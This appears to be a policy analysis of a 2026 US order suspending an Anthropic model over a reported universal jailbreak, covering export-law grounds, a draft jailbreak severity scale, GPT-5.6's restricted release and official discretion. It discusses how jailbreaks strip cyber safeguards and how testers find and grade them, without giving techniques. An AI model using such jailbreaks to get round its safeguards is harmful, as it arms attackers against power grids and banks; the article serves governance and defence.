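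Long testing before release could not have ruled out a later discovery. If testers spend 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, the result is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with equally skilled people finding one every 1,000 hours. At that rate, 10,000 such people each trying for an hour on launch day could find ten. Most users are less skilled than professional testers, but there are far more of them. The Decoder reported that participants in a public challenge about a year earlier completely broke a specialised Anthropic defence after roughly 3,700 hours of combined work.

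A threshold triggered by any jailbreak would cover every frontier model, and Anthropic argued that applying it to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The treatment of an earlier model supports Anthropic's complaint of inconsistency. CNAS notes that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, and the US government issued no export control order. Officials could answer that Fable 5's underlying model was more dangerous, so a smaller gap in its safeguards mattered more. That principle is sensible, but it requires a rule that weighs a model's ability together with the strength of its safeguards, and nobody had written one.

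If Sacks's account is accurate, Anthropic's refusal to act was as important as the jailbreak. An authority could write a fairly clear rule for that situation, under which it gives the developer the evidence, sets a deadline for a repair, and restricts the model if the developer misses the deadline. The rule would still need a minimum severity, because no developer can repair every trivial jailbreak within days.

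The order was also poorly matched to the problem. It covered Mythos 5, whose trusted users already had fewer safeguards to get around, so it took a defensive tool away from the people Anthropic had chosen to use it. It targeted foreign nationals, although an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as well. A narrower order could have required Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to an older model until testers had examined the technique. That would have disrupted users much less than a complete shutdown, provided the classifiers could recognise such requests despite the jailbreak.

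### Whether using a model counts as an export

The government relied on export law because no statute specifically allowed it to suspend a dangerous model. It cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation on goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

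The main legal doubt is whether getting an answer from a model counts as receiving an export, since the user never gets the model's weights or code. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, BIS had treated remote use of software as outside its export rules. Congress was considering a bill to bring it inside them. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training their own models on them. Harvard Law Review finds this argument strained, because the rules do not treat the mere possibility of access to a technology as a release of it.

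One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide. An authority that wants to suspend models based on test findings would be safer with a statute written for that purpose, such as those now before Congress.

### A scale for jailbreaks

In early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to get an initial level.

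| Criterion | What the assessor asks | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond their existing tools? | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets and kinds of attack does it work? | A single vulnerability | Many different attacks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the known technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
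| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero on it ends the assessment at CJS-0. Anthropic would presumably put the Amazon finding there, since it says weaker models could do the same. If the NSA was right that the guardrails could be removed entirely, the finding would score highly on both capability gain and breadth. On either view, discoverability would be low while Amazon kept the technique confidential. The scale would therefore have narrowed the argument in June to a question that testers could investigate, though it would not have settled it.

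Breadth distinguishes a trick that exposes one flaw from a technique that an attacker can reuse against many targets. Ease of weaponisation concerns skill with AI models and capability gain concerns skill in hacking, so a jailbreak might require an expert in prompting but produce an attack that a novice could run.

Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding the scores works roughly like multiplying the underlying risks. But the sum can hide an extreme score. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and 0 on everything else has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four criteria, although the first might enable a capable attacker to carry out a devastating attack. The draft therefore treats the calculated level as a minimum, which an assessor can raise but not lower. An assessor might raise it, for example, if attackers could exploit a flaw for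 a long time before anyone could fix it.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while help with a common attack that already appears in tutorials rates CJS-0. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell, a serious software flaw, before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe, but one that reveals it today rates CJS-0 because every scanner can find it. The scale therefore measures how much risk a jailbreak adds to what already exists, and that baseline rises over time. The usual danger of measuring risk this way is that small increases add up.

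The draft does not specify when a government should act. Anthropic promises an immediate response to the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that criminals are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, but an authority that waited for such damage would step in far too late. CNAS had proposed a similar scale on 26 June and linked it to responses ranging from fixing the jailbreak to checking users' identities to cutting off public access. Its criteria include whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks that a model carries out as an agent. CNAS also proposed that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models, which would have provided an independent check on Anthropic's central claim.

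Anthropic called its scale an early draft when it published it. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a shared standard was only "beginning to emerge". They welcomed the draft but warned that developers grade jailbreaks in their own products and have a reason to understate them. They proposed that an independent body receive and grade reports instead. Anthropic appears not to have published a final version of the scale by early December 2026.

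### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Thirteen days after the order to Anthropic, it emerged that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, and that officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate.

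OpenAI agreed. It launched the model on 26 June for about 20 government-approved companies and planned a broad release in the following weeks, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and had expected to stagger the release, but not to need approval for each customer.

The trigger here was the model's ability, and it was no better defined than the trigger in Anthropic's case. "Mythos-like" could refer to a score on any of several benchmarks. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, below its Critical level for cybersecurity. A company with a slightly weaker model could not have known whether to expect the same request.

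Still, the restriction on GPT-5.6 did less harm than the order to Anthropic. Nobody lost a tool they had already built into their work, and some defenders could use the model straight away. If officials were too cautious, they probably delayed wider access by a few weeks. A limited release is therefore a better response than suspension when the evidence is uncertain, as long as the limits have an end date or a clear condition for lifting them.

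Fortune reported that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but any company that refused would have known what had happened to Anthropic. OpenAI objected to making the arrangement a "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders, businesses and other users.

### The argument over official discretion

The Cato Institute argues that the government can now pull a model from the market without published criteria, a threshold it has to meet or a way to appeal. It fears that a president could use this power against a company whose product seemed "too woke". Its claim about appeals goes too far, since Legion LegalTech went to court. The rest of the criticism fits the events of June well, when officials gave their reasons in a private letter and the public learned its contents from a news organisation.

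Officials have since suggested that they would use the power again. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the formally voluntary route in Executive Order 14409. According to Cato, Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, has said that the government would probably impose export controls on a company that did not "cooperate". Cooperation is an especially poor criterion for suspending a model, because it depends on how a company treats officials and may have little to do with how dangerous the model is.

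The best argument against a fixed list of dangerous findings is that it cannot anticipate every threat. In February 2026, UK AISI developed a new way to attack closed models using only their answers, which CNAS says made jailbreaks easier to find again. A list drawn up in January could easily have missed this method. An authority that had to wait for a new rule each time would act too late. A company could also train its model to stay just below each published threshold, and some evidence may come from intelligence that officials cannot publish.

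This is a good argument for letting an authority act on threats that nobody has listed, but a much weaker one for having no list or for withholding reasons from the company. A law could name the findings that normally justify action, such as a public universal jailbreak in a model above a certain level of ability, and let officials go beyond them in an emergency. Officials who did so would have to give the company their evidence and defend the order before a judge, in private where necessary. The order would expire within weeks unless they renewed it. The FRONTIER Act contains several of these protections, and Anthropic's draft bill would have a judge decide from the start.

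Officials could do part of this without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has identified the technical features that concern it, the bureau could publish them in an existing category of its export control list. Every developer would then know roughly what would prompt an order. Kessler was sceptical of new rules in general and told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

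### Since June

No government appears to have suspended another frontier model as of early December 2026. The notable delays since the suspension, such as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, were the companies' own choices.

When Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week training delay on 30 November, he also called for rules barring developers from training or releasing a model above certain levels of ability unless its safety and security had improved to match, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Such a rule would cover both ability and safeguards, as a case like Fable 5 requires. Whoever writes it would still have to define how much better the safeguards must be for each gain in ability.
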